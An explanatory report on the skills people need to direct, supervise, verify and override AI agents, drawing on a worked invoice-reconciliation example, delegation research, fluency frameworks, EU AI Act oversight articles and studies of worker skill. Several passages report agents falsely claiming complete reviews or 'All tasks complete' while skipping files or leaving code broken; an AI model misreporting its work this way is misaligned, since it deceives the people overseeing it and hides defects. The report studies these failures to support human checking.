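# Skills for instructing, assessing and overriding AI agents

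## What do people still do when an AI agent does the work?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using tools to complete a task. For example, an agent with access to a company's files can open an unpaid invoice, find the order it belongs to, correct the entry in the books and draft an email to the supplier, while a chatbot would only answer a question about the invoice. Programmers were among the first to use agents widely, and much of the research on how people work with them still comes from software development, but the same products now handle spreadsheets, expense claims and written reports. The people who used to carry out the steps increasingly decide what the agent should do, judge its results and step in when it goes wrong.

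### The agent's working cycle

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until the task is complete or it needs something from a person. In the paper's example, an agent files expenses from photos of business trip receipts. It transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap and the agent has no information about the cap, it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again.

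What the agent can do inside that loop depends on the model and three other components listed by Anthropic: the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools, such as email or accounting software; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. A harness can forbid the agent to submit a claim without confirmation. An agent without the expense tool can read a receipt but not file it. People choose most of these settings before the job begins.

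Agents also check their own work. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the code, runs the tests again and then reports. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent in an ordinary session stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, so stopping depends on the agent's own estimate. In programming, a good set of tests gives that estimate some outside support, but a month of accounts gives less, because two errors can cancel out and leave the totals balanced.

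### One job from start to finish

Suppose a finance analyst has the routine job of reconciling roughly 400 supplier invoices for October, which are in a shared folder. The analyst must check that each invoice matches an order the company placed and an entry in its ledger (the record of what it owes and has paid), and explain every mismatch. Doing this by hand takes two working days.

The analyst first decides whether to delegate. *Delegation* means handing an agent a task together with the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) emphasizes this authority and distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into parts, because delegation also assigns responsibility and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. Three of the task features it lists matter a good deal for the invoices. Someone can check a match against the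 documents, though this takes effort. A payment, unlike a draft correction, is hard to undo. The job also needs a lot of background knowledge, such as which suppliers send two copies of everything.

Whether to delegate also depends on time. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay by a business school professor, compares the hours a job takes by hand (H) with the hours needed to instruct the agent, wait and evaluate the result (A), given the probability p that the result is acceptable. Someone who tries the agent once and falls back on doing the job by hand spends A + (1 − p)H hours on average, so delegating saves time when A is smaller than pH. For a job that takes sixteen hours by hand and four with the agent, p must be above one in four. The analyst also has to recognise failures, because a wrong reconciliation that passes the check counts as a success in this calculation.

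Then the analyst decides what to ask for. "Reconcile the October invoices" doesn't specify whether to include invoices dated October but received in November, or whether a difference of three cents is a mismatch. The *scope* of a task is what it includes and excludes, what the agent may do without asking, and what counts as finished. The *brief* is the instructions and context that a person gives the agent to convey the scope. In this brief, the analyst asks the agent to match every invoice dated in October, including scans, on supplier, order number and amount. The agent should ignore differences under a dollar, list all other mismatches, and draft corrections without posting them. The analyst also writes down two *acceptance criteria*, conditions fixed in advance that the output must meet: every invoice in the folder appears exactly once in the result, and every mismatch is listed with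 a reference to the document that shows it.

The user separately decides what the agent may do. Anthropic describes settings under which each kind of action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. The analyst lets the agent read the folder and the ledger freely, requires approval for any email to a supplier, and blocks payments. When the agent wants to send an email, the analyst sees a *permission prompt*, a request to approve that one action before it happens. On a job with dozens of actions, people start to ignore these prompts, which is why some products let the user approve a whole plan at the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but cannot undo an action on a remote system such as a database. It therefore could not undo a change in an accounting system run by another company.

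While the agent works, the analyst decides whether to step in. The agent finds invoices from two companies with nearly the same name and asks whether they are one supplier. This is an *escalation*, in which the agent refers a decision to a person. Later, the analyst sees on the progress display that the agent is matching some invoices on the amount alone, stops it and restates the rule. This is an *intervention*, which means interrupting, correcting or taking over from the agent while it is working.

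The last decision is whether to accept the agent's work. The agent returns a table of 400 invoices, 371 matched and 29 with problems, along with draft corrections and a statement that it has reviewed the whole folder. The table is tidy and the totals agree, so the analyst could read it through, find nothing odd and approve it. But *verification* means gathering evidence that could show the output to be wrong, so the analyst also counts the files in the folder and finds 412. The agent never opened a subfolder containing twelve scanned invoices. This is a *silent defect*, an error that produces no failed test, error message or other visible sign.

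The analyst also finds that the agent has marked a credit note (a supplier's notice that it owes money back) as a duplicate invoice, and changes the entry. This is an *override*, in which a person replaces an agent's decision or output with their own, during the work or after it. Sending the job back for the twelve scans is *rework*, effort spent correcting, redoing or discarding work that had come back as finished. Without the count, the rework would still have been needed, but probably some weeks later, after an unpaid supplier sent a reminder.

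Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* describes a similar job, using a bank statement instead of invoices. The person supplies the statement and a list of accounts. The agent may ask clarifying questions and build a plan for review, then returns a report. In the sample report, 128 of 147 transactions match existing categories, 13 need a new category and 6 have discrepancies. The report lists 3 discrepancies and 13 suggested journal entries, but a reader could not tell from the summary alone which entry addresses which discrepancy. The walkthrough includes an instruction to review the matches but no method for doing so, and the scripted reply that follows begins "These entries look correct."

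### Who directs, who performs, who assesses

The analyst has been playing three roles. The *directing role* is choosing what to delegate and setting its goal, scope and authority. The *performing role* is doing the work with the agent by supplying context, answering its questions, correcting it and doing the parts it cannot. The *assessing role* is deciding whether the output is fit to use.

One person may hold all three roles, as here. In a bigger finance department, a manager might decide that an agent can do reconciliations, an analyst might run the job, and a controller might sign off the month. Splitting the roles lets a second person check the work, but each person may know only part of what happened. A controller who never saw the brief can't tell that the agent followed an instruction to ignore every difference under a dollar.

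When people program with AI agents, they make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce rates as an expert.

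### Neither side sees the whole job

Long before people could delegate work to software, economists studied how a principal delegates a task to an agent, usually another person. Problems arise when the two have different goals or different information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the standard forms of the information problem: hidden action, where the principal cannot observe whether the agent's actions serve her, and hidden information, where she cannot fully judge the agent's abilities before handing over the work. Even an agent that shares the principal's goals can do something she does not want when the two have different information.

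Both apply to the invoices. The analyst sees a table, not the several hundred steps behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's inputs include sources the principal never sees, so it can act on information she would have rejected. Here, that could be an outdated price list in the shared folder. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of the failures that users report, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent also has discretion over how it describes its own work.

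Anthropic says that Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. But reading the whole log of a 400-invoice job would take almost as long as doing the job by hand, so in practice most of the log goes unread.

The analyst also knows things the agent does not. One supplier is in a legal dispute, the auditors complained about rounding last year, and the finance director will look first at freight costs. None of this is in the folder. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper on personal assistants, treats the person's state as something an agent can only estimate and never observes directly. A brief gives the agent some of the analyst's knowledge, but the analyst will not think to write down all of it.

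*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts how the economists Jensen and Meckling, in 1976, divided the cost of delegation into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Bonding is the assurance the agent provides, which for software means built-in limits. Residual loss is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the principal's. Giving an agent wider authority, as an analyst does by allowing corrections to post automatically, reduces the cost of monitoring because there is less to review, but it leaves more actions that can go wrong.

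### How far an agent resembles an employee

Much of what managers know about delegating to people also applies to AI agents. Every field has its own documents for telling people what to do, and One Useful Thing lists software requirements, film shot lists and US Marines orders as examples that also work well as instructions to agents. Most of them cover the aim and the reason for it, the limits of authority, what "done" looks like, and what to check before reporting back. The essay credits this kind of knowledge for the success of a class of mostly executive MBA students, who built working prototypes of start-ups in four days, though few had ever coded. This is one teacher's impression, with no comparison group. Familiar mistakes in delegation also carry over. Tomašev and colleagues point to research in aviation and medicine in which senior people overestimate what juniors know and so give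 under-specified requests, while the juniors hesitate to object. An agent trained to follow instructions may be just as unlikely to challenge a bad one.

Managing agents differs from managing people in speed and volume. One Useful Thing describes GDPval, an OpenAI comparison of models with experienced professionals, in which the tasks took the professionals seven hours on average. The models took minutes, and an expert then needed about an hour to check the result. A manager who gets one reconciliation every two days from a junior analyst could get twelve from agents by lunchtime, and checking them would take about twelve hours.

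The agent also lacks the analyst's background knowledge. An employee who learned in March that a supplier bills twice will still know it in October. According to Anthropic, each new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversations unless the user or the agent has saved notes for it to load. During a long session, the software summarizes older material, and detailed instructions from the beginning can get lost.

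Calling an agent a colleague may hide these differences. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) reports an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and others gave HR and finance managers documents containing errors, attributed to an AI tool, a human colleague or an "AI team member". Across all the managers, the differences were not statistically significant. Among those whose organisations already had AI "employees", the team-member label reduced the intensity of checking by 16% compared with the tool label. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cites Wiles for an 18% fall in errors caught, without limiting the finding to a subgroup. A subgroup result is weaker evidence than that wording suggests, but it is relevant to a finance department that has put an agent on its organisation chart, because the effect appeared in organisations of that kind.

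For someone assessing the work, the most important difference between an agent and an employee is how far their reports can be trusted. An employee who opened half the invoices and signed for all of them would be risking their job, but an agent has no job to lose and can produce the same confident summary whether or not it did the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing tasks, including a security audit and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. They planted defects in the files and used the transcripts to see which files each agent had opened. All the material fitted within what the models could take in at once, and a file counted as opened if the agent read even one line of it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete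 runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

Runs with these false claims of completeness missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for runs in which the agent had opened everything. Runs in which the agent admitted the gap missed even more, 76.8%, but there the reader at least knows that files remain unread. The tasks were deliberately demanding, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and none came from finance. These percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to an ordinary month of invoices.

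Tests can also fail to reveal that an agent's report is false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database job in which the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables with a certain kind of key, the new code stopped before it reached the indexes.

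## Which skills do directing, performing and assessing each require?

The analyst in the invoice job found the missing scans by counting files, which takes no knowledge of accounting. Recognising that a credit note was not a duplicate invoice did require that knowledge, and blocking payments before the job started required some thought about what an agent might do with access to them. A person can have any one of these abilities and lack the others. They are easier to tell apart when described as behaviour a colleague could observe than as qualities like "good judgment".

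### Directing: choosing the job and setting its limits

Someone who chooses tasks well can say, before using the agent, what the result is for and how they will check it. Sharma (2025), in *This Is the Next Vital Job Skill in the AI Economy*, advises people to start from a specific task, its quality standard and a way of verifying the result, instead of wondering what the AI can do. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, writes that a task is ready for delegation when it is well understood and self-contained. Reconciling invoices meets that test, but deciding which suppliers to press over late credits doesn't, because it depends on the history of each relationship, which nobody has written down. People who lack this skill delegate jobs whose results they can't check and keep doing by hand jobs that an agent would do reliably.

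A goal is well stated if a colleague who had never heard of the job could use the brief to tell a finished result from an unfinished one. A good brief gives the purpose as well as the output, since an agent told that the auditors will trace every mismatch can settle small questions that a list of columns leaves open. With a poor brief, the agent may do a related but wrong task very competently. For example, it might reconcile the total for each supplier when the analyst needed every invoice matched.

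Someone who sets authority well chooses the agent's permissions before it starts and specifies when it must refer a decision to a person. Ferrazzi and Smith give the example of a procurement agent that runs an entire sourcing process against targets for cost, quality, risk and compliance, and escalates exceptions and consequential decisions. Without such limits, an agent can change records or spend money based on its own interpretation of the brief.

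### Performing: context, pieces and drift

Supplying context means giving the agent information it cannot find for itself. A person who does it well attaches the list of suppliers that bill twice and mentions the legal dispute before the agent starts. Without this, the agent may treat the unusual suppliers like the others and draft corrections to entries that were right.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the person uses it without being able to state it. Weiss therefore recommends treating early instructions as probes. The person gives the agent a small piece of the job, compares its answer with their own, and turns each difference into an instruction. In Weiss's example, someone asks a chatbot for help writing "a pattern" and could get a knitting pattern or a guitar scale. In the next attempt, they explain that a pattern is a common solution to a recurring problem, and in the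 one after that, they tell the chatbot to ask questions until it has enough information. But according to Weiss, the more structured the instructions become, the less sensitive the person is to anything they failed to anticipate.

Decomposing work means asking for it in pieces that can be checked separately. For an analysis of competitors, Sharma suggests requesting the size of the market, then a profile of each competitor, and only then the strategic implications. For the invoices, the analyst could ask for the supplier, order number and amount from each document and check twenty of the results against the originals before the matching begins. Otherwise, a misread amount leads to a false mismatch and then a draft correction, and the analyst has to trace the error back to its source.

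Drift is a gradual departure from the brief during the work, such as when the agent began matching some invoices on the amount alone. The analyst noticed this by comparing the agent's work with the rule in the brief. Comparing it with what the agent was doing ten minutes earlier doesn't reveal slow drift. A person who misses drift finds out at the end, perhaps after the agent has applied the wrong rule to 300 invoices.

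### Assessing: knowing the trade, testing and refusing

People with domain knowledge have an idea of what a result should look like before they see it. An experienced accountant opening October's reconciliation might expect twenty to forty mismatches, most of them in freight, and would distrust a table with none. Someone without that experience can judge little beyond the presentation. Sharma mentions a research report with more than 100 citations. Only a reader who knows the subject can tell whether that number indicates thoroughness or an overload of information.

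The assessor tests a claim by checking it against a source outside the agent's report that could contradict it, such as the folder, the ledger or the supplier's own statement. Rereading the report does not protect against the false claims of completeness that Smyth and colleagues found. A good result last month does not protect against them either, because an agent can respond to the same instructions differently each time. Sharma therefore recommends setting the criteria for accuracy and completeness in advance and applying them to every output.

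Rejecting work that looks finished takes authority as well as skill. The assessor sends the work back, names the criterion it fails and accepts the delay. An analyst who finds, an hour before the month closes, that a table is missing twelve invoices has to tell a manager that the books will be late. If the analyst notes the gap but approves the table anyway, the controller will reasonably take the approval to mean that the table is complete.

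### The four-part fluency framework

The academics Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed a widely taught list of such skills with Anthropic, and Anthropic's *AI Fluency* defines its four competencies. *Delegation* is deciding which work people should do and which AI should do. *Description* is communicating with the AI, *discernment* is evaluating what it produces and how it behaves, and *diligence* is using it responsibly. Each competency has three subdivisions, most of which fit one role better than the others, though Dakan and Feller don't assign them to roles.

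| Competency | Subdivision | What the person does | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Problem awareness | Understands the goal and the nature of the work before involving AI | Directing |
| Delegation | Platform awareness | Knows what different AI systems can and cannot do | Directing |
| Delegation | Task delegation | Divides the work between people and AI by their strengths | Directing |
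| Description | Product description | Defines the output, its format, audience and style | Directing |
| Description | Process description | Defines how the AI should approach the work, for instance step by step | Directing or performing |
| Description | Performance description | Defines how the AI should behave, for instance concisely or as a challenger | Performing |
| Discernment | Product discernment | Judges whether the output is accurate, appropriate, coherent and relevant | Assessing |
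| Discernment | Process discernment | Looks for faulty logic and lapses of attention in how the AI got there | Performing or assessing |
| Discernment | Performance discernment | Judges whether the AI's way of communicating is working | Performing |
| Diligence | Creation diligence | Takes care over which systems to use and how | Directing |
| Diligence | Transparency diligence | Is honest about AI's part in the work with everyone who needs to know | All three |
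| Diligence | Deployment diligence | Verifies and vouches for what they use or share | Assessing |

Description and discernment both cover product, process and performance. Someone working alone can therefore respond to a disappointing product by rechecking how they described it. This works less well when the roles are split, because a controller who judges a reconciliation without having seen the brief can't check whether the instructions caused a fault.

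Dakan and Feller include a mode of use called *agency*, in which a person configures an AI to work independently on their behalf. But none of their twelve subdivisions covers limiting what the AI may do while it works. One of them, task delegation, covers dividing up the work but not permissions, the part of delegation that Tomašev and colleagues emphasize.

The framework also omits the skill of stopping an agent in the middle of a task. Process discernment would lead someone to notice a bad step, but the framework doesn't cover what to do next. With a chatbot this hardly matters, since the reply is over in seconds and nothing happens until the person acts on it. But when an agent is posting corrections to a ledger, the person has to know how to halt it, which corrections have already gone through, and whether to resume the job, reverse it or finish it by hand.

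### How much supervision each arrangement needs

How much of this skill a job requires depends on how much freedom the agent has. Weiss separates that freedom into autonomy (how large a task the AI handles independently) and initiative (whether it starts without waiting for a person). Combining high and low levels of each gives four patterns.

In *Instruction*, the AI has low autonomy and low initiative. The person prompts, reads each reply and corrects it, which suits work whose rules the person hasn't yet spelled out. *Delegation*, in Weiss's narrower sense of the word, combines high autonomy with low initiative. The AI waits to be told, then does a whole job within set boundaries. The person checks selected outputs, and when one is wrong, takes back control and reconsiders how they structured the task. *Assistance* combines low autonomy with high initiative. The AI starts unprompted but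 does only a small part of the work. For example, agents inside a text editor comment on the claims in a writer's latest changes, and the writer has to check that the part still fits the whole. In *Co-creation*, the AI has high autonomy and high initiative. In an example from Weiss, agents propose themes in a study of interview material, and the researcher revises them until satisfied. The person has to keep reasserting their own judgment so that the result remains theirs.

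The invoice job follows the Delegation pattern and shows a weakness of checking a sample of the output. The twelve missing scans were not in the output, so no sample of its rows could have revealed them. The analyst would have to sample the folder instead, and twenty files picked at random from the 412 would include at least one of the missing twelve only about 45% of the time. Counting the files shows that some are missing every time and takes a minute.

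Weiss derives the patterns from theory and offers no data on whether people who follow them do better. The paper also assumes an expert user who can assess the output, and Weiss notes that the patterns don't directly apply to novices.

Ferrazzi and Smith, who advise companies on teamwork, start with the person's attitude instead. They report that people think about agents using one of five mental models.

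| Mental model | What the person does | Supervision | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Orders one bounded task, such as summarising a meeting | Evaluates each output | Continuing this way once the agent acts more independently |
| Intern | Gives context, corrects and coaches | Inspects the work closely, then widens responsibility | Micromanaging work the agent already does reliably |
| Service provider | Sets the outcome, standards, decision rights and escalation rules | Looks at review points and escalated exceptions | Losing sight of how the agent gets its results |
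| Teammate | Develops ideas and coordinates work with the agent | Gives feedback throughout | Assuming the agent shares context or responsibility |
| Expert | Asks for analysis beyond their own ability | Questions the conclusion before deciding | Deferring to it |

Ferrazzi and Smith cite a 2025 survey in which 76% of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. Interns, teammates and experts are all coworkers but need quite different supervision, so calling an agent a coworker does little to determine how to supervise it. Within a single week, the same agent might also act as a service provider on a routine purchase and need an intern's supervision on an unfamiliar one.

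The article is an opinion piece and doesn't explain where its five models came from, so they are more useful as prompts for thought than as findings about how people behave. One weakness of the intern model is that managers give interns more responsibility because interns are learning, whereas an agent that starts each session without the last one's conversation has learned only what someone saved for it. The expert model needs the most care because the person may be unable to judge what they are asking about.

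Ferrazzi and Smith would let an agent's demonstrated reliability help decide how closely to supervise it. That is sensible, but people can come to trust an automated system too much because it has worked well so far. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), warns of this tendency, called automation bias. A manager who checks less because of a good record therefore still needs to check some of the work to know whether the agent remains reliable.

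### What law and public bodies require

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act applies to organisations that use *high-risk* AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Training a reviewer is therefore not enough if their manager won't let them reject a result.

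Article 14, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, concerns how companies design these systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This covers the action missing from Dakan and Feller's list. A safe state is hard for an agent to reach, because stopping halfway through forty linked corrections can leave the ledger worse than before.

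Neither article defines how much competence is enough, and neither applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, with new starting dates for the rules on oversight. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

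An agent that reconciles invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk class, but the employer still has a duty under Article 4, which covers AI literacy and has applied since 2 February 2025. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) recounts that the article originally required organisations to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems. Since 27 July 2026 they must only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what staff already know, the context of use and the people affected. The European Union also added a sentence saying that employers need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. An employer can comply by making a reasonable effort, even if some of its staff remain poor at checking an agent's work.

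Interface, a policy research group, proposes specifying the duty in three cumulative tiers. Everyone would learn what AI is, what risks it carries and whom to alert. People who use AI in their jobs would also learn how their systems fail, how to verify outputs and when to escalate. Only those who operate or oversee high-risk systems would have to learn how to recognise malfunctions and when and how to intervene or override, and they would have a documented assessment at least once a year. This is a sensible way to comply with the Act, but it would leave the invoice analyst without training in stopping an agent, even one with permission to post corrections. The Act ranks systems largely by what people use them for, and an agent can do a lot of damage in work that the Act does not class as high-risk.

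Outside the EU, official frameworks are mostly voluntary. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026), issued in February, includes "Direct AI Effectively" and "Evaluate AI Outputs" among its five content areas. Directing covers background information, clear prompts, relevant data and follow-up requests. Evaluating covers checking facts against trusted sources, looking for missing steps and faulty assumptions, and asking whether the output serves its purpose. The department concentrates on generative AI and places "managing and building AI systems" above the basic level, so directing covers prompting but not granting authority. The department says workers should use judgment in deciding how to interpret, use or revise an output, but doesn't list rejecting it.

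England's standard is more basic. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) lists six skills for people using simple AI tools, including writing clear instructions and analysing information with AI, which covers checking outputs for errors. Anyone who completes an approved course covering all six receives a virtual badge.

Singapore's framework is the only one of these written specifically for agents. Under it, according to Conventus Law's legal summary, *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should teach people to use and oversee agents, and should give those who build agents into their own work enough training to keep their foundational skills. An accountant who uses an agent to reconcile invoices would therefore still need to be able to reconcile them without it.

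### Are these just management skills?

Sharma, who builds agent workflows for companies, argues that the skills are largely those of managing people. In the most successful deployments Sharma has seen, people treat an agent as they would a junior analyst, with clear expectations, quality checks and repeated feedback. This is a vendor's impression, unsupported by figures, but it is plausible for directing. Every week, managers choose what to delegate, explain its purpose and say what the other person may decide. Anyone who has run a project is also familiar with breaking it into stages and checking the work after each.

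Skill at supplying context transfers less fully from managing people to directing agents, because an agent lacks the background knowledge that employees build up. Experienced managers may even be at a disadvantage, since they are used to staff who understand incomplete instructions.

The claim is much weaker for assessing. Sharma concedes that evaluating an agent's output takes domain expertise, and Weiss assumes that expertise in the patterns. Managers often supervise work they can't do, as a defender of the management view could point out. A hospital director doesn't know how to operate, and a chief executive may never have written a contract. But they rarely judge such work by inspecting it. They rely on the surgeon's licence and reputation, on colleagues who would speak up, and on a lawyer's risk of being disbarred for making things up. None of these safeguards applies to an agent, so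 someone has to inspect its work directly.

Agents also make it easier for people to produce work outside their own field. Ferrazzi and Smith describe a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which commercial staff using AI put more technical thinking into their product ideas, and research staff put in more commercial thinking. Less experienced participants performed more like colleagues with deeper knowledge of product development. But a marketer who can now produce a technically ambitious proposal may still be unable to tell whether the chemistry works.

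Some checks need no specialist knowledge. Anyone can count the files, see whether a reference leads to the right document and confirm that every invoice appears once. A manager from another department could have found the twelve missing scans, but would probably have let the credit note through. A company that puts a capable general manager in charge of its agents therefore also needs an accountant to sign off the accounts, with enough time to check them and the authority to send them back.

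## How is skill in working with agents measured, and what predicts it?

The analyst's good reconciliation in October may be due to skill in working with agents, but it may also be due to a strong agent, easy invoices or luck. One person doing one job doesn't provide enough information to separate these explanations, so researchers have compared many people across several agents or tasks, or had a language model read the logs of a very large number of real sessions.

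### Separating the worker from the agent

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 386 working sessions from 93 freelancers in the United States, who had an average of 9.6 years of experience in their occupations. Each worker received tasks from their own field and a randomly chosen agent to do them with. One task was to produce a spreadsheet itinerary for a client travelling to a wedding in Istanbul. Three of the five agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) run in a command-line window. Claude Cowork is a desktop version of Claude Code for people who don't program, and Manus runs in a browser.

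Shao and colleagues automated the grading because experts need about an hour to grade one such piece of work. An AI agent read the task and its files and wrote a marking scheme worth 100 points, 40 of them for correctness. Two agents built on models from different companies then marked the submitted files, and the session's score was the average of their marks. On 135 pieces of work, these scores correlated at 0.66 (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement) with scores based on marking schemes written by people, or at 0.72 without three outliers. That is good enough to compare groups, but any one score could be quite inaccurate.

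Each score is the joint result of a person and an agent. To divide the credit, Shao and colleagues adapted a method that online games use to rank players from the results of their teams. They assume that

score = agent skill + human skill + noise,

where the noise covers everything else, including luck and errors in grading. The method keeps an estimate of each agent's and each worker's skill, along with a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. After each session it compares the actual score with the expected one, which is the sum of the two estimates. It then moves each estimate by

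change = surprise × (variance of that estimate ÷ total variance),

where the surprise is the actual score minus the expected score, and the total variance is the sum of the agent's, the worker's and the noise. This simple form holds when the two estimates start out independent of each other.

Suppose the agent's estimate is 60 with a variance of 4, the worker's is 10 with a variance of 16, and the noise has a variance of 80. The expected score is 70. If the session scores 85, the surprise is 15 and the total variance is 100. The agent's estimate rises by 15 × 4/100 = 0.6, to 60.6, and the worker's rises by 15 × 16/100 = 2.4, to 12.4. The worker's estimate moves more because it was less certain. The remaining 12 points are treated as noise. The variances also shrink, to 3.84 and 13.44, so another surprise of the same size would move both estimates less.

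A high score in one session could be due to the worker or the agent. If the same worker then does well with three other agents, the method attributes more of the original success to the worker and lowers its estimate of the first agent. It can separate the two because workers used several agents and each agent worked with many people.

The equation has no term for task difficulty. This is a minor problem when comparing agents, because they were assigned at random. But workers received tasks from their own occupations, so those in fields with harder tasks will look less skilled. The published score is also deliberately conservative. It is the estimated skill minus three standard deviations, so a worker who completes five tasks can outrank an equally skilled one who completes two.

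The method also seems to understate the uncertainty in its estimates. It gives a probability above 99.9% that Claude Cowork is better to work with than Claude Code. But when Shao and colleagues recalculated the ranking on 10,000 random resamples of the sessions, Claude Code came first in 23% of them. Each agent's estimate is based on nearly eighty sessions and each worker's on about four, so the estimates for individual workers must be much less reliable. Shao and colleagues warn against using them to screen or evaluate workers for employment.

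### What the better workers had in common

Shao and colleagues also ran agents alone on the same tasks, with instructions written by AI researchers. Workers in the top quarter by estimated skill did better with an agent than the same agent did alone 74% of the time, compared with 27% for workers in the bottom quarter.

This gap is probably too large, because Shao and colleagues sorted workers using skill estimates from the same sessions as the wins. If all workers were equally skilled and had an even chance of beating the agent on each of four tasks, some would still win three or four times by luck. Sorting them by number of wins would produce a top quarter that won 81% of the time and a bottom quarter that won 19%, a wider gap than the one in the study. Sorting by estimated skill instead of wins reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A fairer test would rank workers on some of their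 sessions and compare their win rates in the others.

On average, having a person involved made little difference. Sessions averaged 78.6, while the three command-line agents averaged between 77.2 and 79.4 working alone. The comparison is rough because the sessions also include two agents without a published solo score, but it suggests that people who improved the agent's work roughly offset those who made it worse.

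A survey that the workers filled in before starting gives better evidence that they really differed in skill. Workers who were more familiar with language models had higher estimated skill (a rank correlation of 0.297, p = 0.010), as did those who were more comfortable delegating important work to an agent (0.238, p = 0.041). The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if no relationship existed. Most attitudes, including trust in agents, did not predict skill. The survey had nine relevant questions, and even if none were related to skill, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one passed the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The result for comfort with delegating therefore deserves little weight. The result for familiarity is more convincing, but familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in workers' ranks.

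Trust in agents rose more during the study among workers who got less out of them. It rose by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale in the lower half by skill, compared with 0.16 points in the upper half.

A language model checked the log of each session for 11 behaviours from Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, such as stating a goal before asking for help. Sessions with more of these behaviours tended to score higher (r = 0.262), but the number of messages the worker sent had no significant correlation with the score (r = 0.046, p = 0.371). The behaviour that best predicted the score was saying who the output was for. Sessions in which the worker did this averaged 84.7 points, compared with 68.1 for the rest.

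Six of the 11 behaviours correlated significantly with the score, and all six involve writing instructions: naming the audience, describing the tone, giving examples of good work, telling the agent how to behave, stating the goal and specifying the format. Checking facts and challenging the agent's reasoning had no significant correlation with the score. Checking may still help, because the conversation log omits checks made elsewhere, such as adding up a column in a spreadsheet. People may also check more when the output already looks bad, which would hide any benefit.

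Part of the correlation may also come from differences between the agents. Claude Cowork had the highest skill estimate, and its users showed the most fluency behaviours, an average of 6 out of 11. An interface that encourages people to explain themselves could make its users look more fluent than they would with a different agent.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's study of programming with agents is far larger, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. By this estimate, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

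A model also rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

A model judged whether each session succeeded, meaning that the person accomplished what they set out to do. A session counted as a *verified success* only if the transcript also contained at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as tests passing, a saved code change that matched the request, or the person explicitly saying that the result was right. A session was in trouble if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if it was in trouble, failed and ended without a line of code.

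| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

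These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject and month, and a similar estimated value, and adjust for whether the user worked in software. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Experts also got more done with each message. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice prompt.

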